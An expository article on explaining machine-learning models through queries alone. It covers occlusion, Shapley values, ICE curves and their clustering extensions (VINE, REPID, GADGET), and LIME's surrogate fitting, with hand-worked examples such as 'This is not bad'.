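# Explaining a model from its inputs and outputs alone: ICE, LIME, Anchors and related perturbation methods

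## What does it mean to explain a model by querying it?

A machine-learning model turns an input into a prediction. For example, it might label a photograph "pomeranian" or estimate the probability of default from a loan application. Large models do this through so many arithmetical steps that reading them doesn't provide a usable reason for any one prediction. One family of explanation methods therefore uses only the model's inputs and outputs. These methods alter the input, run the model again and compare the outputs. After enough repetitions, they summarise the comparisons as a curve, a set of weights or a rule. Researchers call them perturbation-based because they perturb the input, and model-agnostic because the procedure is the same for any kind of model. The best known include ICE (individual conditional expectation), LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) and Anchors.

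Mathematically, the model is a function f that takes an input x and returns f(x). Someone has black-box access, or query access, if they can submit inputs and read outputs but cannot see the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), its activations (the intermediate values it computes) or its gradients (the rates at which the output changes as each input feature changes by a tiny amount). Explanation methods that use gradients normally need the model's internals to compute them.

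### Who can only query, and who chooses to

Customers who rent a model through an API, a programming interface that accepts inputs and returns outputs, are in this position. So are people who use proprietary software at work, and most outside auditors. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), third parties who examine the most advanced AI systems often get only API access, at the developer's discretion. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes the typical black-box investigator as a regulator or incident-response team that arrives after something has gone wrong. A business that has built a product on someone else's model is slightly better off because it has the logs and prompts, but it lacks the weights, so it still has to query the model to find out why it gave a particular answer.

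*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) describes how competition is making companies more restrictive about their data and architectures, with partial exceptions such as Llama 4, Qwen and DeepSeek. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) points to recent laws in New York City, California and the EU as signs of momentum towards compulsory audits. People who can only query the models will probably carry out some of these audits.

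How much a query reveals depends on whether the model returns a score or only a label. Suppose a spam filter gives a message a score of 0.97, and deleting one word lowers the score to 0.71. An investigator who sees the scores can tell that the word mattered, but one who sees only labels gets "spam" both times, so the word looks irrelevant. The label changes only when the altered input crosses the boundary between two classes, so an investigator who sees only labels needs bigger alterations, or many more of them. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced LIME, allows f(x) to be either a probability or a yes/no indicator, and treats the model as a black box in both cases. Writers on AI audits define black-box access more narrowly. *Frontier AI Auditing* places sampling probabilities in an intermediate "gray-box" tier, and *Expanding External Access To Frontier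 AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) does the same with log-probabilities. By that standard, black-box access to a language model may mean access only to the text it produces.

Besides the first sense of "black box", *An Interpretable Probabilistic Approach for Demystifying Black-box Predictive Models* (2020) gives a second, in which the observer may know the model's internals and still be unable to understand them. For example, someone who has all of a neural network's weights may still not understand how it works. This is one reason people use query methods even on models they could inspect directly.

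There are also practical reasons to explain a model only by querying it. *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) points out that if an explanation method works for only one type of model, users who switch to a better model of a different type have to learn to read a new kind of explanation. *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (2016), by the LIME team, adds that engineers can choose whichever model is most accurate and compare two candidates in the same terms. They can explain a text classifier in words even if it uses word embeddings, which are lists of numbers standing for words. They can also suit the explanation to the reader. The paper mentions one case in which people found 41 rules overwhelming and another in which a user patiently worked through 29,050.

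The same paper also describes drawbacks. A flexible model may use one feature differently depending on the others, so explanations of two predictions can contradict each other, and some legal settings require an exact explanation. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, goes further and argues that explaining black boxes is likely to perpetuate bad practice, and that people should build readable models instead. This is a serious alternative for whoever builds the model, and sometimes an easy one, since Ribeiro and colleagues grant that readable models are as accurate as opaque ones in some applications. It doesn't help an auditor or a customer who has to deal with a model that someone else has already built.

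### The simplest method, and where it breaks

The instance, written x, is the input whose prediction needs explaining, and a perturbation is an altered copy of it. Before altering anything, the investigator has to decide what counts as a part. A single pixel means nothing to a person, so image methods usually work with superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels, while text methods work with words. The interpretable representation lists each patch or word as 1 if present and 0 if absent. Most models cannot accept an input with missing parts, so a removed patch is replaced with a stand-in value called the baseline, commonly grey.

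Occlusion is the plainest method one can build from these pieces: remove one feature, record how far the output drops, put the feature back and go on to the next. The score of feature i is

a_i = f(x) − f(x with feature i replaced by its baseline)

Zeiler and Fergus used the idea in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) to test whether an image classifier located the object in a photograph or relied on its surroundings. They slid a grey square across the photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a picture of a pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face. With the face hidden and the ball in view, the most probable label became "tennis ball". In their examples, the network located the object.

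Occlusion gives a local explanation, which covers a single prediction. A global explanation covers the model's behaviour over a whole dataset. The two can differ, since a feature that matters on average may not matter for this dog. Both kinds should be faithful, meaning that they match what the model does, whether or not they look sensible to a person. A map that scores the dog's face highest is plausible, and people tend to accept it for that reason alone. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* that plausibility is not enough, and that the test is to mask the regions and measure the response.

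Occlusion can fail that test on a very small model. Suppose f takes two features, x1 and x2, each 1 (true) or 0 (false), and returns 1 if at least one is true and 0 otherwise. The instance has both features true, so f(1, 1) = 1, and the baseline for each feature is 0. Removing the first feature gives f(0, 1) = 1, and removing the second gives f(1, 0) = 1. The output doesn't drop in either case, so occlusion scores both features zero, which implies that the prediction depends on neither. Removing both features would show that it does depend on them, since f(0, 0) = 0, but occlusion removes only one feature at a time.

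Štrumbelj and Kononenko used this example against the general explanation methods of their day. Their own method looks at every subset of features. They treat a missing value as unknown, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and ask what output to expect:

- With neither value known, three of the four possible inputs give 1, so the expected output is 3/4.
- With either value known to be 1, the output is certainly 1, a rise of 1/4.
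- With both known, the output is again 1, and the rise is still 1/4.

Separately, the two features would account for 1/4 each, which together exceeds their joint rise by 1/4. Subtracting half of this excess from each feature leaves each with a score of 1/8, so the scores add up to the full rise from 3/4 to 1. This way of dividing a joint result is the Shapley value, which comes from cooperative game theory.

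The opposite error occurs when f requires both features. Removing either one lowers the output from 1 to 0, so occlusion gives each a score of 1, and the scores sum to 2 even though the output changed by only 1. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a similar case in language, in which a sentiment classifier labels "This is not bad" positive because of the combination of "not" and "bad" rather than either word alone.

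Redundancy of the "or" kind must be common in real inputs. A review may praise the food twice, and a photograph of a car usually shows more than one wheel. Researchers are still working on this problem. Gu and colleagues cut images into 64 regions and search for sets of regions that jointly support a prediction, because scoring regions one at a time can miss combinations. In one of their examples, a vision-language model had wrongly answered "yes" to a question about an image. They evaluated the explanation by restoring regions in ranked order and measuring the area under the curve of the model's score. Starting the ranking from a jointly chosen set raised that area from 0.772 to 0.889. This is only one example, but it shows that an effect of this size is possible.

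### Four choices

Checking every subset is feasible for two features, but 20 features require over a million combinations and 64 require about 18 billion billion. Practical methods therefore test only some subsets, and they differ largely in how they choose them. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, showed that 26 published methods differ in only three respects: how they remove features, which model behaviour they explain (usually the score for one class) and how they summarise the results. They also created more than 60 new methods by recombining these choices. For planning queries, it helps to divide the work slightly differently, into what to change, what to replace it with, how many queries to make and how to summarise the outputs.

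The choice of what to change in the input limits what an explanation can express. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". Greying out patches, alone or in combination, will not reveal that rule, because the tone is a property of the whole picture.

The choice of filler matters just as much. A grey square is itself a shape that might affect a classifier's output, and *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes a variant of occlusion that fills the patch with random pixels to reduce this risk. Blurring is another option, but Covert and colleagues note that it fails to remove large smooth objects such as mountains. Other methods fill the gap with values from real data or from a model trained to generate them. In the "or" example, the Shapley scores were 1/8 each when unknown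 values were drawn by coin toss. For the same model and instance, they are 1/2 each if the missing values are fixed at 0.

The number of queries determines how much computation a method needs and, if the method samples at random, how much the result varies between runs. The reader sees a summary of the queries, which may be a score per feature or may come from a surrogate, a simple model fitted to the complicated model's outputs. The main methods compare as follows.

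| Method | What changes | What goes in its place | Queries | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | One feature at a time | A fixed baseline | One per feature, plus the instance | A score per feature |
| ICE | One feature, with the rest held still | Each value in a chosen range | One per value | A curve |
| LIME | Random subsets of features | Grey for image patches, random draws for columns of a table | A preset number of samples | The weights of a linear surrogate |
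| Anchors | Every feature outside a candidate rule | Random draws | Enough to estimate how often the prediction holds | An if-then rule |

There is no neutral way to make these choices. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods that give each feature a score, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that every such method defines importance through its assumptions, and that a heatmap published without those assumptions is hard to interpret. They cite Krishna and colleagues, who compared six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones.

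### What the model does, and two other questions

An explanation obtained by querying a model describes what the model does, but readers often take it to describe the thing being classified. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "car", and the occlusion scores are highest over the highway. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) uses this case to distinguish the body of the car, a cue that stays reliable when the setting changes, from the highway behind it, which merely tends to appear in the same pictures. If the classifier does rely on the highway, an explanation that points to the highway is faithful because it correctly describes what the model does, even though it is a very poor description of what makes something a car.

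The mistake is harder to spot when the feature sounds like a cause. Raising the income figure on a loan application may raise the applicant's score, and a query will show by how much. It can't show whether a better-paid applicant would in fact repay, because it tests only the model. A real pay rise would also change the applicant's savings and debts, which the query leaves fixed. Sarpong and Commey call the confusion of feature scores with causal effects a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes uses.

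Querying a model may not reveal how it computes its output. In the "or" example, one program might return the larger of x1 and x2, and another might return x1 + x2 − x1·x2. The two agree whenever both inputs are 0 or 1, so queries with those inputs can't distinguish them, and any method that works from the answers alone must explain them identically. Finding out which program is running requires looking inside the model. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability do this by tracing a network's internal steps, and Sarpong and Commey treat that work as a separate research programme.

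Zeiler and Fergus could examine both a network's internals and its outputs. For one photograph of a car with lettering on it, the strongest feature in the last convolutional layer responded to the lettering, but the output was most sensitive to the wheel. An investigator with only query access would have found the wheel's effect on the output but not the internal response to the lettering.

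## How does ICE show what one feature does to each prediction?

Occlusion compares a feature's real value with a baseline. That works for an image patch, which is either present or missing. But a numerical feature such as income can take many values, and a model's output may rise over one part of the range and fall over another. ICE therefore tries the whole range and draws a curve of the outputs for each instance. It was developed from the partial dependence plot, which draws a single average curve for a whole dataset.

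### From one average curve to many

Friedman (2001), in *Greedy Function Approximation*, introduced partial dependence to interpret models built from many small decision trees, and noted that it works for any black-box predictor. Write v for the value of the feature of interest and c for the values of all the other features together, so that the model's output is f(v, c). The partial dependence at v is the expected output when the feature equals v and c varies as it does in the population. With a dataset of N rows, where c_i stands for the other features of row i, the estimate is an average:

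PD(v) = E[f(v, c)] ≈ (1/N) · Σ_i f(v, c_i)

To find the height of the curve at an income of £30,000, an analyst sets every loan applicant's income to £30,000, leaves the rest of each application alone and averages the model's outputs. Friedman chose this over averaging only the outputs for applicants who really earn £30,000, because low earners also tend to have low savings, and that curve would mix the effect of savings into the effect of income. His method avoids this mixing, but it queries the model on some combinations that may never occur in real data.

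Friedman recommended the average as a summary only if the shape of the curve doesn't depend too strongly on the other features. As a check, he suggested drawing the curve for a few rows picked at random. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2014), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, turned this check into a method by drawing the curve for every row. The curve for row i is

ICE_i(v) = f(v, c_i)

and the partial dependence at v is the average of the N curves at that point. *midr* (2025) calls a single one a ceteris paribus ("other things equal") curve. It is local in the sense that it describes one row, although it covers the feature's whole range. The procedure is as follows:

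1. Choose a feature and a grid of m values for it. Goldstein and colleagues use every value in the dataset, while many later users take evenly spaced values or quantiles.
2. Take the first row and hold all its other features fixed.
3. Put each grid value into the row in turn, query the model and record the output.
4. Join the m outputs into a curve.
5. Repeat for the other rows and draw all the curves on the same axes.

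This takes N × m queries. For 1,000 rows, a grid of all 1,000 observed values takes a million queries, and a grid of 20 values takes 20,000. Explaining a single prediction with the 20-value grid takes only 20. Partial dependence uses the same queries as the full ICE plot, so anyone who has computed the average has already computed the individual curves.

### An average that hides two opposite slopes

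Goldstein and colleagues demonstrate the problem with simulated data from the formula

Y = 0.2·X1 − 5·X2 + 10·X2·[X3 ≥ 0] + noise

where the square bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and each feature is a random number between −1 and 1. When X3 is zero or more, the two terms containing X2 combine to +5·X2. When X3 is negative, only −5·X2 remains. For two rows that both have X1 = 0.5, the formula without noise gives these values:

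| | X2 = −1 | X2 = 0 | X2 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row with X3 = 0.3 | −4.9 | 0.1 | 5.1 |
| Row with X3 = −0.3 | 5.1 | 0.1 | −4.9 |
| Average | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Goldstein and colleagues generated 1,000 rows and trained a boosted-tree model on them. The partial dependence plot for X2 was close to flat, so a reader would conclude that X2 hardly matters. The ICE plot had two bundles of roughly straight lines, one rising and one falling, because X2 has a large effect on nearly every prediction and the direction of that effect depends on X3.

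According to Friedman, the average curve describes a feature's effect completely if the model either adds that effect to the effect of the other features or multiplies the two. The model here multiplies X2 by either +5 or −5, but the average curve still fails because that factor averages to zero. So the multiplicative case holds only if the factor's average isn't zero. *Beyond Additive Decompositions* (2026) contains a similar example, in which upright and upside-down U-shaped curves cancel out.

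### Centred and derivative curves

Real ICE plots are rarely this tidy. The curves start at different heights because the rows differ in other ways, and a difference in height can obscure a difference in shape. Centred ICE removes it by subtracting each curve's own value at a reference point v*, usually the lowest or highest value in the data:

centred ICE_i(v) = f(v, c_i) − f(v*, c_i)

If v* is the minimum, every curve starts at zero, and each curve's height at the other end is the total effect of moving the feature across its range. Goldstein and colleagues tried this on a random forest, another model made of many decision trees, that predicted house prices in areas of Boston. The average curve for the age of the homes was almost flat, perhaps declining slightly. The centred curves spread both upward and downward, and by the end they differed by up to about 14% of the observed range of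 prices.

Derivative ICE plots the slope of each curve instead of its height. The analyst smooths each curve and estimates its slope from the recorded outputs, so the method doesn't need access to the model's gradients. In the Boston data, the slopes were all near zero while the age feature was below about 60. Above that, some were positive and others negative. Colouring the curves by rooms per home suggested a reason, as the predicted price tended to rise with age in areas where homes had many rooms and fall where they had few.

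The derivative plot also helps find where in a feature's range an interaction occurs. In the simulated example, the X3 curve for a row with X2 = 0.8 jumps from about −4 to +4 as X3 passes zero, and the curve for a row with X2 = −0.8 drops by the same amount. The curves are flat everywhere else. For the trained model, Goldstein and colleagues found that the slopes varied mainly between X3 = −0.025 and X3 = 0.025, a stretch they call a region of interaction. They locate it by plotting the standard deviation of the slopes at each value of the feature.

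### Why parallel curves rule out an interaction

A feature interacts with the others if its effect on the output depends on their values. Without any interaction, the model has the additive form f(v, c) = g(v) + h(c), in which g depends only on the feature of interest and h only on the rest. The gap between the curves of rows i and k is then

f(v, c_i) − f(v, c_k) = h(c_i) − h(c_k)

The term g(v) cancels, so the gap is the same at every v and the curves are parallel. Conversely, if the curves are parallel for all possible c, then f(v, c) − f(v*, c) is the same for every c. Calling this difference g(v) gives f(v, c) = g(v) + f(v*, c), which is additive. In practice, an analyst sees curves only for the rows in the dataset, so parallel curves are strong evidence of additivity among rows like those.

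If two curves cross, the gap between them changes sign, so it can't be constant and the model must contain an interaction. Curves that never cross can also show an interaction, for example when both rise but one is twice as steep as the other.

Whether curves look parallel also depends on the scale of the output. Suppose a feature adds 1 to the log-odds of default for every applicant. An applicant who starts at a probability of 0.50 moves to 0.73, and one who starts at 0.95 moves to 0.98. The curves are parallel in log-odds but not in probability. Goldstein and colleagues plot log-odds in an example on diabetes, and anyone who can query a model for probabilities can convert them to log-odds. Without this conversion, an analyst may mistake the compression of probabilities near 0 and 1 for an interaction between features.

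### The depression trial

One of the ICE paper's examples uses real data from a clinical trial of treatments for depression. Without the placebo group, the data covered 156 patients who had received either cognitive therapy (a form of one-to-one counselling) or paroxetine (an antidepressant). The outcome was the patient's score on the Hamilton scale after 15 weeks, where a lower score means less depression. A standard linear analysis had found no statistically significant difference between the two treatments.

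Goldstein and colleagues fitted BART (Bayesian additive regression trees), a flexible tree-based model, to the treatment and 37 other facts about each patient. Since treatment has only two values, each ICE curve is a straight line between two predictions for the same patient, one with the treatment the patient received and one with the alternative. The whole plot needs just 312 queries.

The average line was flat, which agreed with the earlier analysis. But the individual lines crossed, and after centring they ranged from a fall of about 3 points to a rise of about 3 points, a spread of almost 20% of the observed range of scores. Colouring the lines by marital status showed that the model generally predicted better results from cognitive therapy for married patients and from paroxetine for unmarried ones.

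This would matter a great deal to a clinician if it were true of patients as well as of the model, but it may not be. The model accounted for about 40% of the variation in scores among the patients it was fitted to, and a flexible model with 38 inputs and 156 rows can easily pick up chance patterns. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a guide for clinical researchers, warns that differences between ICE curves can come from noise, overfitting or limited data.

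### The line-up test

Goldstein and colleagues respond to this worry with a visual test, which works like a police line-up. The viewer sees 20 plots, of which one is real and 19 come from artificial data with no interaction between treatment and anything else. If the viewer can pick out the real one, the pattern is probably more than noise. They make the 19 decoys as follows:

1. Fit an additive model to the real data, with one part for the feature of interest and another for everything else.
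2. Record the residuals, which are the differences between this model's predictions and the real outcomes.
3. Shuffle the residuals, or flip their signs at random, and add them back to the predictions. The result is a fake set of outcomes with realistic noise and no true interaction.
4. Train the original kind of model, such as BART, on the fake outcomes and draw its ICE plot.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there are 19 decoys, then insert the real plot at a random position.

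The decoys needn't have parallel curves, since a flexible model can fit spurious interactions to noise. They show the viewer how much the curves' shapes might differ by chance. If the real data were also additive, a viewer would pick the right plot by luck one time in 20, so a correct choice counts as significant at the 5% level.

The real plot was easy to identify in the depression data, and Goldstein and colleagues think it would have stood out among more than 20 plots. The result was weaker for a neural network that predicted tasters' scores for 5,000 Portuguese white wines. The real plot for pH was one of the two most extreme, and a viewer could easily have chosen the other.

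The test provides evidence about the world, which an ICE plot alone can't, but only about whether the effect of treatment simply adds to the effects of everything else. Rejecting additivity doesn't establish that marital status is responsible or confirm the 3-point figure for any patient. The result also depends on the additive model in step 1, because a poor fit there produces unrealistic decoys. If a viewer fails to pick out the real plot, the data may still be non-additive in ways these plots don't reveal. Someone who has already seen the real plot can't take the test fairly.

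Claims about the model itself don't require such a test, because the curves are its actual outputs. If a clinic used this BART model to choose treatments, it would tend to give married and unmarried patients different treatments, whether or not the difference in benefit was real.

### Where ICE plots fall short

ICE varies one feature at a time, so a single curve can fail in the same way as occlusion. In the earlier "or" example, where both features are true, both ICE curves are flat. A feature's curve rises in rows where the other feature is false, so the full plot does reveal the dependence, but someone who draws only the curves for their own case will miss it. Varying both features together would solve this, but with 20 values each it takes 400 queries per row and produces a surface for every row, and nobody can read hundreds of overlapping surfaces.

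Even simple curves become unreadable in large numbers. A popular dataset on bicycle rentals would put 17,379 lines on one plot, one for each row. *SpICE* (2023) reports that the software package h2o draws only ten curves, for rows at the deciles of the observed outcome, and considers the result oversimplified. It suggests drawing a stratified sample of curves in semi-transparent lines. Sampling keeps the plot legible, but it may leave out a small group of people whom the model treats differently, and finding such groups is a main reason for using ICE.

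An ICE plot also doesn't rank features. Friedman advised measuring importance separately and then plotting the most important features. In the simulated example, the average curve for X1 rises by 0.4 across its range, while the average curve for X2 is flat. A ranking based on average curves would therefore put X1 above X2, even though moving X2 across its range changes each prediction by about 10. A ranking based on the individual curves avoids this mistake, and *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations* (2025) uses these curves to measure each input's influence.

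Finally, crossing curves show that the feature interacts with another, but not which one. Goldstein and colleagues identified marital status as the other feature by colouring the lines. With 37 candidates, though, an analyst may have to try many colourings, and a pattern that depends on two other features at once may not show up in any of them.

### Grouping the curves

The software that Goldstein and colleagues released could cluster ICE curves, but they left that use to later research. *VINE* (Britton, 2019) developed this clustering into a method for finding groups of rows that the model treats alike. The program clusters curves with similar slopes, uses a decision tree with a single split to label each cluster with a condition such as "not a working day", and merges clusters with nearly the same label. On the bicycle data, the average curve for the hour of the day peaked at the morning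 and evening rush hours. VINE separated out weekends and holidays, when predicted rentals rose more steadily and the rush-hour peaks largely disappeared.

Britton also measured how much a reader could learn from each kind of plot, using a program to simulate an ideal reader. For a given row, the program read each feature's contribution from the relevant curve, added the contributions to the average prediction and compared the total with the model's real output. VINE's group curves did better than partial dependence on all three datasets and better than ICE on two of them, even though the ICE test used the row's own curves. Britton suspects that averaging within groups smooths out instabilities in the individual curves.

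Double counting probably plays a part too. When the output depends on two features jointly, each feature's ICE curve includes the joint effect, so adding the contributions counts it twice. The same happened with occlusion for the model that required both features. Individual ICE curves are therefore a poor basis for explaining a prediction as a sum of feature contributions, though they may still be useful for spotting interactions.

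Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio (2022), in *REPID*, criticise VINE for clustering first and looking for an explanation afterwards. The user has to guess the number of clusters, and the labels may overlap. In one of their simulations, asking for five clusters produced groups that still mixed curves of different shapes. REPID instead looks for the explanation directly. It tries every possible split of the data on every other feature and chooses the one that leaves the curves within each half most alike. The quantity it minimises, added up over the two halves, is

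R = Σ_v Σ_i (ICE_i(v) − average ICE(v))²

after shifting each curve so that its own mean is zero. The program then splits each half again until the improvement becomes too small. Herbinger and colleagues prove that R depends only on interactions with the feature of interest, so a fall in R measures how much of the interaction a split accounts for.

They tested it on a formula much like Goldstein's, in which the slope of x2 is 16, 8, 0 or −8 depending on x3 and on the sign of x1. The first split used x3 and removed 83.5% of the spread between curves. The next two used x1 and brought the total removed to 97.5%, so four average curves could replace 500 individual ones with very little loss.

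REPID's explanation was less complete on real data. In a model of survival on the Titanic, the average curve for age fell until about 20 and then levelled off. REPID found that the effect of age depended most on sex, then on passenger class and fare. Predicted survival fell steeply between infancy and the twenties for men in the middle and lower classes, but stayed high at every age for women in the upper and middle classes or with expensive tickets. The splits accounted for 64% of the spread, so individual passengers could still differ considerably from their group's curve. Decision trees can also change their splits after small changes in the data, although Herbinger and colleagues report stable interaction scores over repeated simulations.

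REPID forms separate groups for each feature, which makes it hard to compare several features at once. Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023) introduced GADGET in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*. It finds one set of groups for several features and also works with effect curves other than partial dependence. *GRANITE* (2026) generalises the idea further and chooses regions in which different explanation methods disagree less. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) uses the bicycle data to show a drawback of shared groups. The effect of the hour depends on whether it is a working day, but humidity interacts with no other feature, so a shared split would give humidity two curves when it needs only one. Separate groups seem better for understanding one feature, and shared groups for describing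 how the model treats one kind of case.

The same 2026 paper uses the groups to build a new predictor, a conditionally additive local model (CALM), instead of explaining an existing one. A program trains a black-box model, uses the spread of its ICE curves to find the groups, and then fits one curve per feature and group to the original data. By default, each feature has at most four curves, and a prediction is the sum of the values from the relevant curves. On 24 datasets, CALMs never did worse than the purely additive baseline, and their accuracy was broadly comparable to that of models with explicit pairwise interactions. This is close to Rudin's recommendation to use a readable model in place of an explained black box, but building a CALM requires training data. A customer with only an API could still use REPID or GADGET, given realistic inputs to query.

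## How does LIME fit a simple model around one prediction?

ICE changes one feature at a time, so it has trouble dividing a prediction among features that interact. LIME removes features in random combinations, records the model's output each time and fits a small linear model to the results. The linear model's weights are the explanation. For a film review that a classifier labels positive, the explanation might be a list of ten words, each with a positive or negative weight.

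### What LIME minimises

The linear model is a surrogate for the model being explained. Write x′ for the interpretable representation of the instance, which is a list of ones because every word or patch is present. A mask z′ is a copy of that list in which some ones have become zeros, and z is the altered input that the mask produces. The surrogate predicts the output from the mask alone:

g(z′) = w0 + w1·z′1 + … + wd·z′d

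Ribeiro and colleagues define the best surrogate as the one with the lowest total of two quantities:

L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g)

The first, L, is the surrogate's error on the altered inputs, weighted so that inputs close to the instance count for more:

L(f, g, π_x) = Σ π_x(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here D is a distance and σ is the kernel width. The weight π_x is 1 at the instance itself and falls towards 0 as the distance grows. A large σ lets distant inputs count almost as much as near ones, and choosing it well is a separate problem. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *LIMEtree*, report that the image software uses a default width of 0.25 and takes the square root of the exponential. With the cosine distance, which they use, the weight is 0.98 for a copy missing one patch in ten, 0.50 for one missing half its patches, and about 0.02 for one missing nine in ten.

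The second quantity, Ω, penalises the surrogate's complexity. The definition allows any readable kind of surrogate, so for a decision tree Ω could be the tree's depth. For linear surrogates, Ribeiro and colleagues set a hard limit of K non-zero weights, so Ω is zero if the surrogate has K or fewer and infinite if it has more.

### The algorithm

Finding the exact minimum would mean fitting a surrogate to every possible set of K features. There are about 10 billion ways to choose 10 words from 50, so LIME uses a shortcut called the Lasso. This is a form of regression that adds a penalty proportional to the absolute size of the weights. Under a heavy penalty, every weight is zero. As the penalty relaxes, features enter the model, and LIME stops when K of them are in. The full procedure is as follows:

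1. Divide the instance into d words or patches.
2. Draw a mask by choosing at random how many parts to keep and then which ones.
3. Rebuild an input from the mask, with the baseline in place of the missing parts.
4. Query the model on this input and record the output.
5. Compute the input's weight from its distance to the instance.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until there are N samples.
7. Select K features with the Lasso.
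8. Fit those K features again by weighted least squares.

The final fit is necessary because the Lasso's penalty shrinks the chosen features' weights towards zero. Least squares has no such penalty, so refitting with it undoes the shrinkage.

The image software that Sokol and Flach describe differs from this procedure in two ways. It replaces the last step with ridge regression, which penalises the squares of the weights, and it keeps or removes each part with equal probability. With 20 parts, the procedure above removes exactly one part about once in 20 draws, but the image software does so only about once in 52,000. Its sample therefore contains almost none of the inputs most similar to the instance, whatever weight the kernel would have given them.

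Querying the model takes up nearly all of LIME's running time, which does not depend on the size of the training set. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 samples to explain a prediction from a random forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining a prediction from Inception, Google's image classifier at the time, took about ten minutes.

### Text, images and tables

For text, the interpretable representation has one entry for each distinct word in the passage, and setting an entry to zero deletes that word. Text is the cleanest case because many text classifiers accept input of any length, so the word can simply be left out. Some versions replace it with a placeholder such as "UNK" instead, according to *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025), a survey of LIME and its variants.

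For images, the units are superpixels. Ribeiro and colleagues grey out the missing ones, while the software fills each with its own average colour. The explanation usually shows the original photograph with only the highest-weighted superpixels visible. Each explanation covers one class, so a photograph with several likely labels needs several explanations. Inception gave one photograph probabilities of 0.32 for "electric guitar", 0.24 for "acoustic guitar" and 0.21 for "Labrador". Ribeiro and colleagues explained all three with K = 10. The superpixels for "electric guitar" included the fretboard, which suggested why the network had confused one kind of guitar with the other.

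Tables are harder because a column such as income always has a value. LIME's software cuts each numerical column into bins, by default at the quartiles, which divide the data into four groups of equal size. Suppose a loan applicant earns £30,000 and the third bin runs from £28,000 to £37,000. The interpretable feature is "income between £28,000 and £37,000". The software draws new values for every column in roughly the proportions found in the training data, and marks the feature 1 if the new income falls in the applicant's bin and 0 otherwise. An outsider who can only query the model has to supply some typical data in place of the training data.

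The weight therefore compares being inside the bin with being anywhere outside it. Sokol and Flach point out that the bin boundaries bias the explanation, much as the fill colour does for images. The sign of the weight can also mislead. Suppose the model's average approval score in the four income bins is 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, with no interactions. For an applicant in the third bin, income gets a weight of +0.13, because that bin's score is 0.6 and the other three average 0.47. An applicant in the second bin gets −0.13 by the same calculation. The model treats income the same way for both applicants, and an ICE curve would rise for both, but someone who reads the weights as slopes would conclude that a higher income helps one and harms the other.

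### "Not bad", worked by hand

The sentence "This is not bad" is short enough that we can fit LIME's simple model by hand. Suppose a sentiment model gives it a positive score of 0.9. The score is 0.3 without "bad", 0.1 without "not", and 0.4 without either. Masking these two words gives only four combinations, so there is no need to sample.

If all four masks have equal weight, least squares sets each coefficient to the average effect of adding its word. Adding "not" raises the score from 0.1 to 0.9 (+0.8) when "bad" is present and lowers it from 0.4 to 0.3 (−0.1) when "bad" is absent, so its coefficient is 0.35. For "bad", the two changes are +0.6 and −0.3, so its coefficient is 0.15. The constant w0 is 0.175, so the surrogate predicts 0.175 + 0.35 + 0.15 = 0.675 for the full sentence.

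If the weight halves for each word removed, the weights are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25. LIME's exponential kernel gives these weights when its width is about 1.2 and D is the Euclidean distance between masks, because D² is then the number of words removed. With these weights, the effect of "not" when "bad" is present counts twice as much as its effect when "bad" is absent, so its coefficient is (2 × 0.8 − 0.1) / 3 = 0.50. The coefficient for "bad" is (2 × 0.6 − 0.3) / 3 = 0.30, and w0 is zero.

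| Words present | Model's score | Surrogate, equal weights | Surrogate, halved weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not" and "bad" | 0.9 | 0.675 | 0.80 |
| "not" only | 0.3 | 0.525 | 0.50 |
| "bad" only | 0.1 | 0.325 | 0.30 |
| Neither | 0.4 | 0.175 | 0.00 |

The halved weights bring the surrogate closer to the model at the instance, but both surrogates describe the model badly. This formula reproduces all four scores exactly:

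score = 0.4 − 0.1·not − 0.3·bad + 0.9·not·bad

Each word lowers the score when it appears without the other, and the pair adds 0.9. A linear surrogate has no term for the pair, so it spreads the 0.9 over the two words and makes both look positive. The second surrogate predicts that deleting "bad" from the full sentence will lower the score by 0.30, but the score actually falls by 0.6.

Sokol and Flach found the reverse problem in a photograph that Inception labelled "Eskimo dog" with a probability of 83%. LIME gave the two most important patches weights of 0.4 and 0.3. With only the first patch visible, the probability was 77%. Revealing the second raised it to 81%, a gain of 4 percentage points instead of the 30 expected from its weight. The patches were next to each other and probably carried much of the same information, as in the earlier "or" example.

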